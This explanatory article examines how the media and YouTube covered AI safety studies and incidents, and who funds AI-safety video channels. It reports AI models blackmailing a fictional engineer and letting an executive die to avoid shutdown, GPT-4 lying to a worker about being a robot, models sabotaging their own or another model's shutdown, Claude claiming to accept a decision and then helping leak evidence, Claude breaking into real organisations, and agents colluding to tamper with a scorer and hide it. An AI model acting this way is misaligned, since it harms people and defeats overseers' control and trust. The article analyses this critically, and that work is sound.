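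The size of the increase is another reason for doubt. Half of all channels and videos have a click-through rate between 2% and 10%, and even a rise from 2% to 10% would multiply views by only five for the same number of impressions. If the flop had 100,000 views, for instance, 10 million would be a hundredfold rise, and most of it would have to come from YouTube showing the thumbnail to many more people or from other websites. A better title can help to get a video shown more widely, since YouTube takes viewers' responses into account, but so can attention from a larger channel. The Upworthy result does not explain the jump either, because each extra negative word there raised clicks by about 2%, and Spartz replaced one negative word with another.

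Spartz may still be right that the title made the difference, since the word is stronger and makes a familiar blackmail story new. But his account is better evidence of what creators learn from one another than of the title's effect, because he offered it as advice on framing research papers for large audiences.

### The reaction video and the McGregor clip

Asmongold, a streamer known for his videos about games, took up the video on his larger channel, Asmongold TV. In *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, he plays almost all of the Species narration over about 28 minutes, pausing to comment. His title goes further than the opening of the Species video. "Just" presents a study as breaking news, "someone" suggests a real person, and nothing indicates that this was a test.

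Asmongold's video keeps more of the research than reaction videos usually do, because he lets the narrator speak at length. His viewers hear about the sting operation, the drop from 96% to 37% and the effect of a model believing it is being tested. His own comments lead away from the research. When the narrator says that Claude Opus let the man die over half the time, Asmongold jokes, "That's it? Oh this AI sucks!" When DeepSeek comes up, he asks whether that is the AI from China, though its rate was only one point higher than Claude Sonnet 3.6's. He suggests that the results might mean AI is closer to sentience than people think, which the study did not test. Several times he says that the models think as he does, and he recalls breaking his recorder at school to get out of music lessons.

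He also gives his own explanation of the behaviour, that a model must continue to exist to continue its work. This is close to what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with many different goals would have the same reason to stay switched on. The Species narrator explains the idea much later in the video. This explanation fits the blackmail scenario, but neither man mentions the espionage scenario, in which models leaked documents without any threat to themselves.

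Near the end, Asmongold links to the original video and asks his viewers to like it, noting that the channel has only 170,000 subscribers. The Inquirer later put the figure at more than 300,000. Some of the video's 10 million views may have come through him, though it is unclear whether he reacted before or after the title change. A viewer then points him to the pinned comment under the Species video, which reports a blackmail rate of 0% for the newest Claude model. Asmongold wonders whether the rate is zero because the model detects that it is being monitored. This is a reasonable objection, based on a possibility he has just learned about from the video.

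The results spread again in February 2026, this time without a presenter to explain them. Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK head of policy, had spoken in 2025 at the Sydney Dialogue, a forum on security and technology. According to Green, she said that a model could blackmail the engineer who was going to shut it off "if given the opportunity to do so". When the host asked whether it had also been "ready to kill someone", she said yes and called this "a massive concern".

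ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and sponsors video-makers, posted the exchange as a short clip on X, where it drew 3.7 million views. The clip included McGregor's "could" and "if", but her "yes" answered a question that combined the two experiments. The engineer came from the May test, while the person whom models left to die was an executive in the June study. Green reports that McGregor then acknowledged that the behaviour had occurred in controlled testing.

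The clip made old findings look new. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, called McGregor's remarks a "bombshell" and reproduced an 11 February post that began with "BREAKING" and claimed she had "just revealed" the results. NDTV also wrote that the AI had threatened to kill the engineer, but the models in the emergency scenario cancelled a call for help and threatened nobody. Green criticises the coverage for stripping out context, yet he writes that everything McGregor described had been in the system card for nine months. The emergency scenario came out with the June study, about a month after the card. He also dates that study to October 2025, four months late. These small errors show how easy it is to confuse the two experiments, even for a writer trying to separate the findings from the headlines.

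### Was the scenario contrived?

David Sacks, a technology investor who served as the White House's AI and crypto czar, made the best-known criticism of the blackmail results in a 2026 television interview, which Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes at length. He had also accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in October 2025, but that post on X was a reply to Anthropic's Jack Clark and concerned state regulation, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

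Sacks said that the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get a headline-grabbing result. He argued that blackmail was the only logical outcome of the setup and that the model was following a form of instruction, not scheming. He called the study "irresponsible" and added that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild". In the interview, he was responding to Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board at Google Cloud and had said that every model "burrowed into systems" without authorisation. The published descriptions of the blackmail test do not support her claim, because the researchers gave the models access to the email.

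Much of what Sacks said about the method agrees with the researchers' own account. Lynch wrote of "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude", which is consistent with 200, though his posts do not give that number. The objection also has statistical merit, because a viewer who hears only "96%" can't tell how many prompts failed first. In an extreme invented case, if a team tried 200 prompts and only the last produced any blackmail, at a rate of 96%, the average over all 200 would be under 0.5%.

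The best reply, also in Lynch's posts, is that the team tuned its prompts on a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same prompts then produced blackmail in models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek without any changes. If the team had found a quirk of one model by trying enough prompts, the result should have disappeared in the others. The behaviour is also hard to explain as obedience, since the models did not blackmail anyone when the control prompts left out the threat or the conflict. Salib adds that the instructions were gentler than those in an earlier experiment, which told models to pursue a goal at all costs. The instructions in this test did not rank the goal above other considerations.

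Sacks's point about real use carries less weight. Anthropic had said the same in the study, and Lynch's explanation was that most AI agents at the time could read email but not send it, or needed a person to approve their actions. The lack of cases may therefore reflect limited access more than good behaviour.

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the scenarios were unlikely and took hundreds of attempts to find. It argues that the study aimed to show that the behaviour exists and which conditions bring it out, not how models typically behave. The essay proposes measuring how long it takes people to provoke a behaviour, which would give some idea of how likely it is to happen by accident. That would partly answer Sacks, because the number of attempts would itself be a finding. The essay also wrongly claims that every model had a blackmail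 rate above 80%, when DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick did not, so the study's defenders overstated its results too.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sacks's objection is strong against the claim that AI models blackmail people 96% of the time, but weak against the claim that safety training failed to prevent blackmail when a model had a motive, an opportunity and no better option. Salib takes the researchers' side but also writes that the results do not imply that 96% of future AI email managers would blackmail their bosses.

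Sacks has some support from inside Anthropic on the question of motives. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". The framing therefore began with Anthropic's researchers, who chose a story of adultery and blackmail partly for its effect on an audience, though this doesn't make the results false.

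The same dispute continues over newer tests. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *This is AI out of control* (July 2026) reported that Claude had overruled a fictional chief executive and helped an employee report a safety concern. Its headline included the words "in simulations", and the article noted that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, which raises questions about company incentives.

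### What Anthropic reported in May 2026

*Teaching Claude why*, which Anthropic published a year after the Opus 4 system card, reported that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test, meaning it never resorted to blackmail. Opus 4 had done so up to 96% of the time. The paper also gave an explanation of where the behaviour came from.

Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet (pre-training), then adjust it to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). Anthropic had considered whether post-training accidentally rewarded the blackmail or merely failed to remove something the model had picked up in pre-training. It now believes the second explanation is largely correct. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using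 tools such as email. When the researchers ran a small version of that training on a smaller model, the rate of harmful behaviour fell only slightly.

On X, the company attributed the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web (2026) suggested that the test resembled the usual plot about a cornered AI, and that Claude continued the story the way such stories usually go. This agrees with the researchers' worry about Chekhov's gun, and it suggests a less sinister cause than a will to survive. But the behaviour is still dangerous, because if the mailbox had been real, Johnson would have received the threat whatever had prompted the model to write it.

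The evidence for the role of such stories is indirect. Anthropic found that training on documents about Claude's principles, together with fiction about AIs behaving admirably, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. This shows that good examples can reduce the behaviour, but not that bad ones caused it. Headlines left out this distinction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) was close to Anthropic's own wording. The article quoted the technical version of *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), which says that the model "most likely" learned the behaviour from science fiction. Elon Musk asked on X whether it was the fault of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, and added, "Maybe me too." Rogelberg (2026) reported the exchange in *Maybe me too*, a Fortune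 article whose headline described Claude as "learning to blackmail users", although Claude had blackmailed only characters in a simulation.

The perfect score also has limits, because Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to the test could lower the blackmail rate without improving behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios of this kind, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic said its methods could not yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* nevertheless reported that, according to the company, newer models no longer had the problem at all.

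Silicon Canals, a technology news site, corrected its article on 3 October 2026. The original had presented science fiction as the proven cause and overgeneralised both the 96% and the zero. The corrected version cites a footnote in which Anthropic warns that later models may have come across descriptions of the test in their training data. A model that had read them might recognise Kyle Johnson. Asmongold asked whether the newest Claude scored zero because it knew someone was monitoring it, and that question therefore remains open.

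## Which mistakes recur in coverage of other findings, and when was the alarm accurate?

Much of the coverage of the blackmail tests merged two experiments and turned simulated events into real ones. Reports of other findings go wrong in similar ways, in headlines as well as in videos. Six recurring errors make a finding more alarming than it was:

- Leaving out the scenario. Cox, in *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be 'Vision-Impaired' Human*, reported for Vice in 2023 how a model got a stranger to solve a puzzle for it. Researchers had told the model to hire someone.
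- Leaving out the rate. The headline of Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* ends with the words "and it refused". The model interfered with its shutdown in 7 of 100 runs.
- Choosing a verb that implies a motive. Quinn, in *AI Models Are Refusing to Die, Say Researchers*, wrote about the same runs. The researchers suspected that training had rewarded the models for getting round obstacles.
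- Turning a capability into a habit. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) covered experiments by a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz. They showed that models were capable of sabotaging another model's shutdown in an invented setting, and "will" extends this to every setting.
- Turning a test into an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, lists the puzzle test from Cox's article as Incident 498.
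- Turning a forecast into a result. In the 2023 YouTube video *The AI Dilemma*, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin cited a survey in which half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" supposedly saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. These were personal estimates, and far fewer than 700 people gave one.

Three others make a finding sound less serious than it was:

- "It was only a test." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compared safety tests to improvised theatre. Three months later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations.
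- "It is marketing." Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* has a headline that continues "Real worry or marketing?", although the break-ins had happened.
- "Models have always done this." Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying"?*, answered his own question in the rest of the title, "(According to Experts: No.)". He argued that models had been finding security flaws for years, but the new one got further than its predecessor in an independent test.

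People who correct these errors sometimes make their own. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* called the survey claim false. Of 738 respondents, only 162 answered the question about humans losing control of AI, and 81 of them put the probability of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. "Half" was therefore correct for those who answered. If the organisers chose at random whom to ask, the small sample only widens the margin of error, giving a range of roughly 42% to 58%. A more serious weakness is that 83% of the people contacted never replied, and they may have held different views. The question also set no date for the disaster.

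### The CAPTCHA worker, 2023

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. OpenAI's system card briefly described one test, in which GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, often of warped letters, that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

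ARC later published the exchange in *The TaskRabbit example*. In the prompt, the researchers told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and instructed it to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it. The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account.

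When GPT-4 tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA. It proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. A researcher replaced this proposal with a sentence pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle and, after a second appeared, asked whether it was a robot. "I should not reveal that I am a robot," the model wrote in its reasoning, and it made up a vision impairment. The worker solved the second puzzle too, but it had expired by then, and the researcher ended the test.

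Cox's headline has the order wrong. The worker had already taken the job and solved a puzzle before GPT-4 lied, so GPT-4 did not hire anyone "by pretending" to have poor sight. His article does report ARC's overall finding that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at copying itself and acquiring resources, but the headline leaves it out.

In autumn 2024, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the story on the American talk show *Morning Joe* as though GPT-4 had thought of using TaskRabbit itself. Quanta Magazine found that his version was nearly identical to the one in OpenAI's system card, which mentioned neither the prompt nor the researchers' help.

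Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, used ARC's report to show how much the researchers had contributed. In *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, the blogger thinkingaides describes wondering how a program that could not solve a CAPTCHA had managed to pay anyone, then finding Mitchell's analysis. The program could pay because the prompt included a debit card.

Mitchell's correction applies to the plan more than to the lie. No researcher suggested that GPT-4 deceive the worker, who was a real person, so the entry in the AI Incident Database is not absurd. Quanta's essay explains the lie as the statistically likely thing for a "Mary Brown" to write, but leaves out the line in which the model decided to hide that it was a robot. Quanta corrected the essay four days after publication because it had misdescribed how humans guided the model, but the corrected text still attributes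 the instructions to OpenAI's researchers instead of ARC's.

### Models that resisted shutdown, 2025

In May 2025 Palisade Research asked models to solve simple maths problems one at a time. It warned them that a message might announce the machine's shutdown before they finished, and added, "If that happens, please allow yourself to be shut down." Live Science reported that in 100 runs per model, OpenAI's codex-mini bypassed the shutdown 12 times, o3 seven times and o4-mini once, while the Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied every time. The 95% confidence interval for o3 is roughly 3% to 14%, so "it refused" describes at most about one run in seven. The article included the figures and the word "sometimes", but its headline left out both.

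Xataka On's *OpenAI Just Demonstrated That AI Systems No Longer Obey Unconditionally* credited the study to the wrong organisation, so a reader could mistake an outside group's test for a company's admission. "No longer" also implies a change over time, which a single round of tests can't establish.

Critics suggested that Palisade's instructions were ambiguous, so the group rewrote them to say that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance mostly fell, but Grok 4's rose from 93% to 97%. Live Science covered the results in *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, with a headline that attributed to the study the claim that models "might be developing a new 'survival drive'". Palisade had considered survival among several explanations, but thought the most likely was that some models learn in training to put finishing a task ahead of following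 instructions. The new figures also weakened the case for dismissing the finding because resistance had occurred in only 7 runs in 100.

A team at Google DeepMind, whose company makes Gemini, then tried to separate the possible causes. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar set-up, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro received different instructions over 1,000 runs of each version:

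| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying with shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The team counted a run as a failure even if the model only looked through some files before complying, so the 16% failure rate in the second row is not comparable with Palisade's sabotage rates. With the clearer instructions, neither o3 nor o4-mini tried to avoid shutdown in any of its 500 runs.

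The fourth row is strong evidence against the headline about models "refusing to die". A model that wanted to survive should have resisted most when the researchers threatened to wipe it. The evidence is not conclusive, because Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was a trick, so it may not have treated the threat as real. Palisade's clarified wording also worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's own set-up. The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions were the simpler explanation, but called the original finding a "legitimate concern", since nobody can spell out every priority in advance.

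Some commenters on the post were not reassured, arguing that a clear instruction can override the reasoning "I must stay on to finish" without removing it, and that more capable systems will apply the same reasoning to more tasks. Geoffrey Hinton has made a similar argument. At the Royal Institution in London in July 2025, he described a chatbot that copied itself to another server when researchers planned to replace it, and said "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down".

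Quanta compared Hinton's account with transcripts from Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which the model was told to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that "nothing else matters". Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in the Claude 4 system card, so his account and the transcripts may not describe the same test. He defended his claim by citing instrumental convergence, the argument that survival helps achieve almost any goal. Mitchell replied that people do not behave this way, since someone sent for a cup of coffee doesn't start amassing resources so that nothing can stop them.

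The DeepMind results give each of them some support. Gemini tried to stay on because it had problems left to solve, which fits Hinton's argument, but it gave up that aim as soon as its instructions made it a lower priority.

The same dispute arose over Fortune's article in April 2026. According to Fortune, another Google DeepMind team found that scheming to avoid shutdown fell to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the goal's importance, and that businesses almost never write prompts that do. But the Berkeley and Santa Cruz team had not used such language. In its trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown 99.7% of the time if the two had a history of positive interactions. The headline's "will" is too broad, but the rate it was based on was far higher than o3's.

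### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that only a small group of partners would get access at first. The columnist Thomas Friedman turned this claim about software security into a forecast about intelligence in general, concluding in the New York Times, "Holy cow, super intelligent AI is arriving faster than anticipated."

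After reading the independent assessments, Newport, a computer scientist and podcaster, made a video calling Anthropic's approach "a marketing decision" and arguing that the capability was not new. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the vulnerabilities that researchers gave it, and Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6, which was already released, found more than 500 unknown flaws. No collapse of infrastructure had followed, though some people now feared one from Mythos. This is a fair objection to claims of immediate catastrophe. However, the 2024 study used flaws that were already public, which are easier to exploit than ones nobody has found.

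He also reported that all eight small, cheap models tested had found the flaw that Anthropic showcased. The testers had first isolated the relevant code, so the models didn't have to search a large program for it. Newport presents this as two tests, one from the head of an AI company and one from a security researcher, but the figures and much of the wording are the same, so they may be one test reported twice.

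The UK AI Security Institute was the only body Newport knew of that had tested Mythos Preview directly. On the institute's standard exercises, the model performed about as well as the best competing models or slightly better. On a simulated 32-step attack, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Newport read this as steady progress, which fits the averages. But an average doesn't show how often a model completed the whole attack, which matters most to the owner of a network. Ten attempts would average about 22 steps if they all stopped at step 22, or if three completed the attack and seven stopped at about step 18.

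The title of Newport's video is also more reassuring than its content. He ends by calling the improvement "noticeable" and warning that further jumps of this size will put more pressure on computer systems. His advice to distrust companies' claims until outsiders have checked them is sensible, but a company's interest in a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. "Models have always done this" is accurate about the kind of task, but readers learn little from it about how well the newest model does it.

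### Claude and the fictional chief executive, July 2026

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's headline about the fictional chief executive made clear that the events were simulated, but the choice of details was still striking. Anthropic's 14,000-word post on the research did not identify the executive. The Bureau found in the transcripts that he was a fictional version of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and built its headline on that.

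In the simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as Atlas, an assistant on a fictional Anthropic safety team. Its instructions were to be helpful and honest and to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Atlas found conflicting safety results for a model the company was about to release, and emailed Amodei. He replied that he had reviewed the evidence and "decided to proceed". Atlas answered that it respected the decision as his to make. It then tried to alert outside researchers and, when that failed, gave the evidence to a junior employee, Jenny, and helped her leak it.

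The article opens by saying that the fictional Amodei "told it to stop", but he gives no such order in the reply that the Bureau quotes, and the article later says only that he was "in effect" telling Atlas to stand down. "Disobeyed" is therefore a little strong. The headline leaves out the more worrying part, that Atlas claimed to accept the decision and then worked against it. The article gives no rate, so readers cannot tell whether Claude did this in most runs or in one.

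The phrase "AI out of control" came from the lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, who also led the blackmail study. He accepted that Claude's motives might have been ethical and asked who would be accountable for a leak that nobody had instructed it to make. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, objected that researchers can arrange the outcome, much as David Sacks did about the blackmail test. He also told the Bureau that Anthropic "seems to have an incentive" to present AI as dangerous. Shenk's objection doesn't address Lynch's concern that Claude had acted without instructions.

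### The break-ins disclosed in July 2026

On 21 July, the day after the Bureau's story, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that in 6 of 141,006 test runs Claude had gained unauthorised access to a total of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, the same month as the argument over Mythos Preview.

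The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

| Model | Runs | What happened | What it did as signs appeared that the target was real |
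|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Entered one company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | Considered that it might be on the real internet, decided that it was not, and continued |
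| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Liron Shapira, who hosts the YouTube show *Doom Debates*, covered both companies under the title "Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE". Claude did break into real organisations, so the core of the title is true. Even "rampage" is close to accurate for the run that scanned 9,000 targets, but it is misleading for Anthropic's tests as a whole, because the title refers to 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500.

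That rate could reassure people too much. It covers every run in which Claude might have obtained internet access, and Anthropic does not report how many of those runs had an open connection. The break-in rate among runs with an open connection could be much higher.

Shapira was wrong about the cause. He told viewers that Claude had "woken up" while Anthropic was training it, left the data centre during the night and attacked companies through zero-days (previously unknown flaws). Claude broke in during evaluations because it had been told to attack a target, and it used basic methods. The zero-day was part of OpenAI's incident, so the video combined two events, much as the blackmail coverage had. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* made a similar mistake and attributed it to Anthropic, writing that the models "managed to escape, the company said". Anthropic had written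 that Claude never deliberately tried to escape in any of the incidents. Other outlets were both brief and accurate, including PBS in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* and Axios in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Anthropic, by contrast, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions). The false statement in the prompt supports this view, because a model that believes it is in an exercise has a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

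This explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic writes that when the model recognised a system as real and kept going, it assumed the system was part of the challenge, but Anthropic's more detailed account gives that reasoning for only two of the four runs. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that the environment was staged, partly because the systems showed the year 2026.

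Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" because its most recent model stopped, but acknowledged that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It later tested two newer models in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. They took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at "concerning rates".

Constellation Research had some reason to raise the question of marketing, since the disclosure let Anthropic contrast itself favourably with OpenAI. But the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions, so the company could probably have stayed silent with little harm to itself. The events were also real, whereas Shenk suspected that the simulation with Jenny was invented to suit a story. Willison (2026), who quoted the number of runs on his blog, called Anthropic's cases "less impressive" than OpenAI's.

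Outside investigators soon showed that OpenAI's case was larger than the early coverage suggested. In August, METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their investigation of the behaviour of agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by themselves. According to the summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

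Shapira had called the OpenAI agents a "swarm" before these numbers came out, and the word still fits. He was only partly right about their motive. He said they had broken in to steal the answer key, because knowing the official answer is safer than working it out. Some agents did look for solutions to specific tasks, but the most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The agents also tried to hide their cheating, though the investigators found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Nothing in this summary suggests that they were trying to survive or meant Hugging Face any harm.

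Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. A title that blames "ChatGPT" would therefore mislead viewers about which system was responsible.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and "absolutely wild". This reaction from someone who had studied the evidence is a good reason to think the alarm was justified here, even where videos had the details wrong. The investigation may understate the scale, since it covered one week and relied on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. It did not cover how far the intruders got or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

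## Who makes these videos, and who pays for them?

Some people who make videos about AI safety findings cover nothing else, while others normally cover science, games or technology news. Many earn their living from advertising or donations. Several have also taken money from groups that want the public to take AI risk more seriously, and technology investors have paid for a campaign with the opposite aim.

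### The channels

| Channel | What it makes | Reported audience | Tie to an AI safety group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Narrated videos about AI risk | More than 300,000 subscribers (April 2026) | Drew Spartz, who runs it, mentors creators on the Frame Fellowship |
| Siliconversations | Animations about AI safety | 150,000 subscribers (2026) | Its creator has endorsed the same fellowship |
| AI in Context | Documentaries about AI risk | 6 million views for its first video (October 2025) | Part of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit |
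| SciShow | General science | 1.8 million views for one episode (April 2026) | ControlAI sponsored that episode |
| Veritasium | General science | More than 20 million subscribers (April 2026) | AI safety advocates have approached its hosts |

The figures for Species, SciShow and Veritasium come from The Philadelphia Inquirer, and the Siliconversations figure comes from *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, a post by one of the Frame Fellowship's two founders. Subscriber counts and the views of a single video measure different things, so the table gives only a rough idea of size.

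AI in Context is a well-funded new channel. In *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, Messinger and Floyd (2025) put the cost of its first video at about $50,000, not counting staff time, or less than one cent per view. They thought the video's success was probably luck. Their second video used a real event, in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok posted abuse on X and called itself "MechaHitler", to introduce topics such as loss of control and the race between AI companies. A colleague wrote that the team had tried not to sensationalise the story. The title still describes a change in the AI itself, although the makers attribute the event to a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) that went live by accident.

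Spartz has recently moved from industry news towards stories about how a superhuman AI could take over the world. He told video-makers in Berkeley that such stories reach "the most primal caveman emotion". Viewers can check his blackmail video against its sources, but the takeover stories describe imagined events, so there are no results to check.

Doom Debates, the show behind the "rampage" title, asks its viewers for donations. Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, is its fiscal sponsor, which makes the donations tax-deductible. According to its timestamps, the livestream *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* (Shapira, 2026) spent about 16 minutes on fundraising and about ten on the break-ins. That doesn't show that Shapira chose the title to raise money, but people who fear AI are the most likely donors, and they might give less to a calmer show. News and reaction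 channels funded by advertising need views, so they may be under just as much pressure to use sensational titles.

Research and campaign groups now employ video-makers too. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade Research, told the Berkeley audience that the field had plenty of research and needed people to explain it. He appears in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary that shares his concerns, and the trailer has 5.8 million views on YouTube. When Leighton Woodhouse introduced his first video for The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, he told readers that his job there was making YouTube videos. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, advertised for a head of video. In the advertisement, CAIS called public awareness the biggest bottleneck in AI safety and said it wanted to "maximize the amount of attention that AI safety receives". An alarming title that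 misstates a test could increase that attention while harming public understanding.

### What the safety groups pay for

ControlAI, which posted the McGregor clip, can reach far more people by paying other YouTube channels than through its own. The videos on its channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration in 2025 received 1.6 million and the SciShow episode received slightly more. One of these collaborations is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which combines a threat with a curiosity gap.

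The Future of Life Institute (FLI), another nonprofit, gives grants instead of buying single episodes. On the application page for its *Digital Media Accelerator*, FLI says it is looking for creators who already have a following, preferably ones who will cover AI safety regularly. It might fund a series of YouTube explainers, a TikTok account with daily AI news or a newsletter about new research papers. The Inquirer reported that FLI had funded 30 projects since starting the programme in 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

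FLI's page lists no right to approve scripts, but choosing what to fund is also a way of framing AI. In September 2026 the institute gave priority to three subjects: the industry's "race-to-replace", harms and incidents involving advanced AI, and the ways people could lose control of it. A video about a model that passed its safety tests would not fit easily under any of them.

The Frame Fellowship trains creators. Its first group of 11, chosen from more than 150 applicants, spent eight weeks in San Francisco between January and March 2026. *The Frame Fellowship*, a listing for applicants, offered flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production resources, but one person who had won a place was still raising money on Manifund for travel and living costs. Manifund, Mox and Explainable presented the fellowship, and ControlAI was among the partners.

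In return, fellows had to devote 60% of their content during the eight weeks to AI's effects on society. The Inquirer gives workplace automation and the risk of catastrophe as examples, so the rule did not require frightening videos, or even videos about safety research. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about AI and jobs. Separately, the founder says 60% of fellows later received funding, contracts or partnerships from groups including FLI and ControlAI. For creators hoping for that support, the prospect of it may matter more than the content rule, because it lasts beyond the eight weeks.

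The founder counted more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece. Before starting Frame, the founder ran campaigns with organisations such as CAIS, one of which got more than 2.5 million views through five creators. Frame's second group, of 14, began a ten-week programme in September 2026. According to *Meet the fellows*, the fellowship's announcement, one fellow will help CAIS turn research into videos for a general audience, and another will work with Andon Labs on a system that "turns AI experiments into public stories". Working alongside researchers could help these video-makers keep details that a press article would lose, but it could also leave them too close to the researchers to say that an experiment was badly designed.

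Mox, which helped to present Frame, had earlier proposed a larger version in *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*. The proposal made the financial case for such programmes by estimating that each dollar spent on AI safety videos bought about 120 minutes of viewing, which it called "attention arbitrage". Like YouTube's watch time, this figure doesn't measure whether a video describes the research correctly.

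Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you'd defile a cow* described a less orthodox effort, a July 2026 residency in Berkeley hosted by the sex researcher Aella and promoted by the musician Grimes. Guests would spend the month making short videos about how AI might kill everyone, so the conclusion was set before anyone wrote a script.

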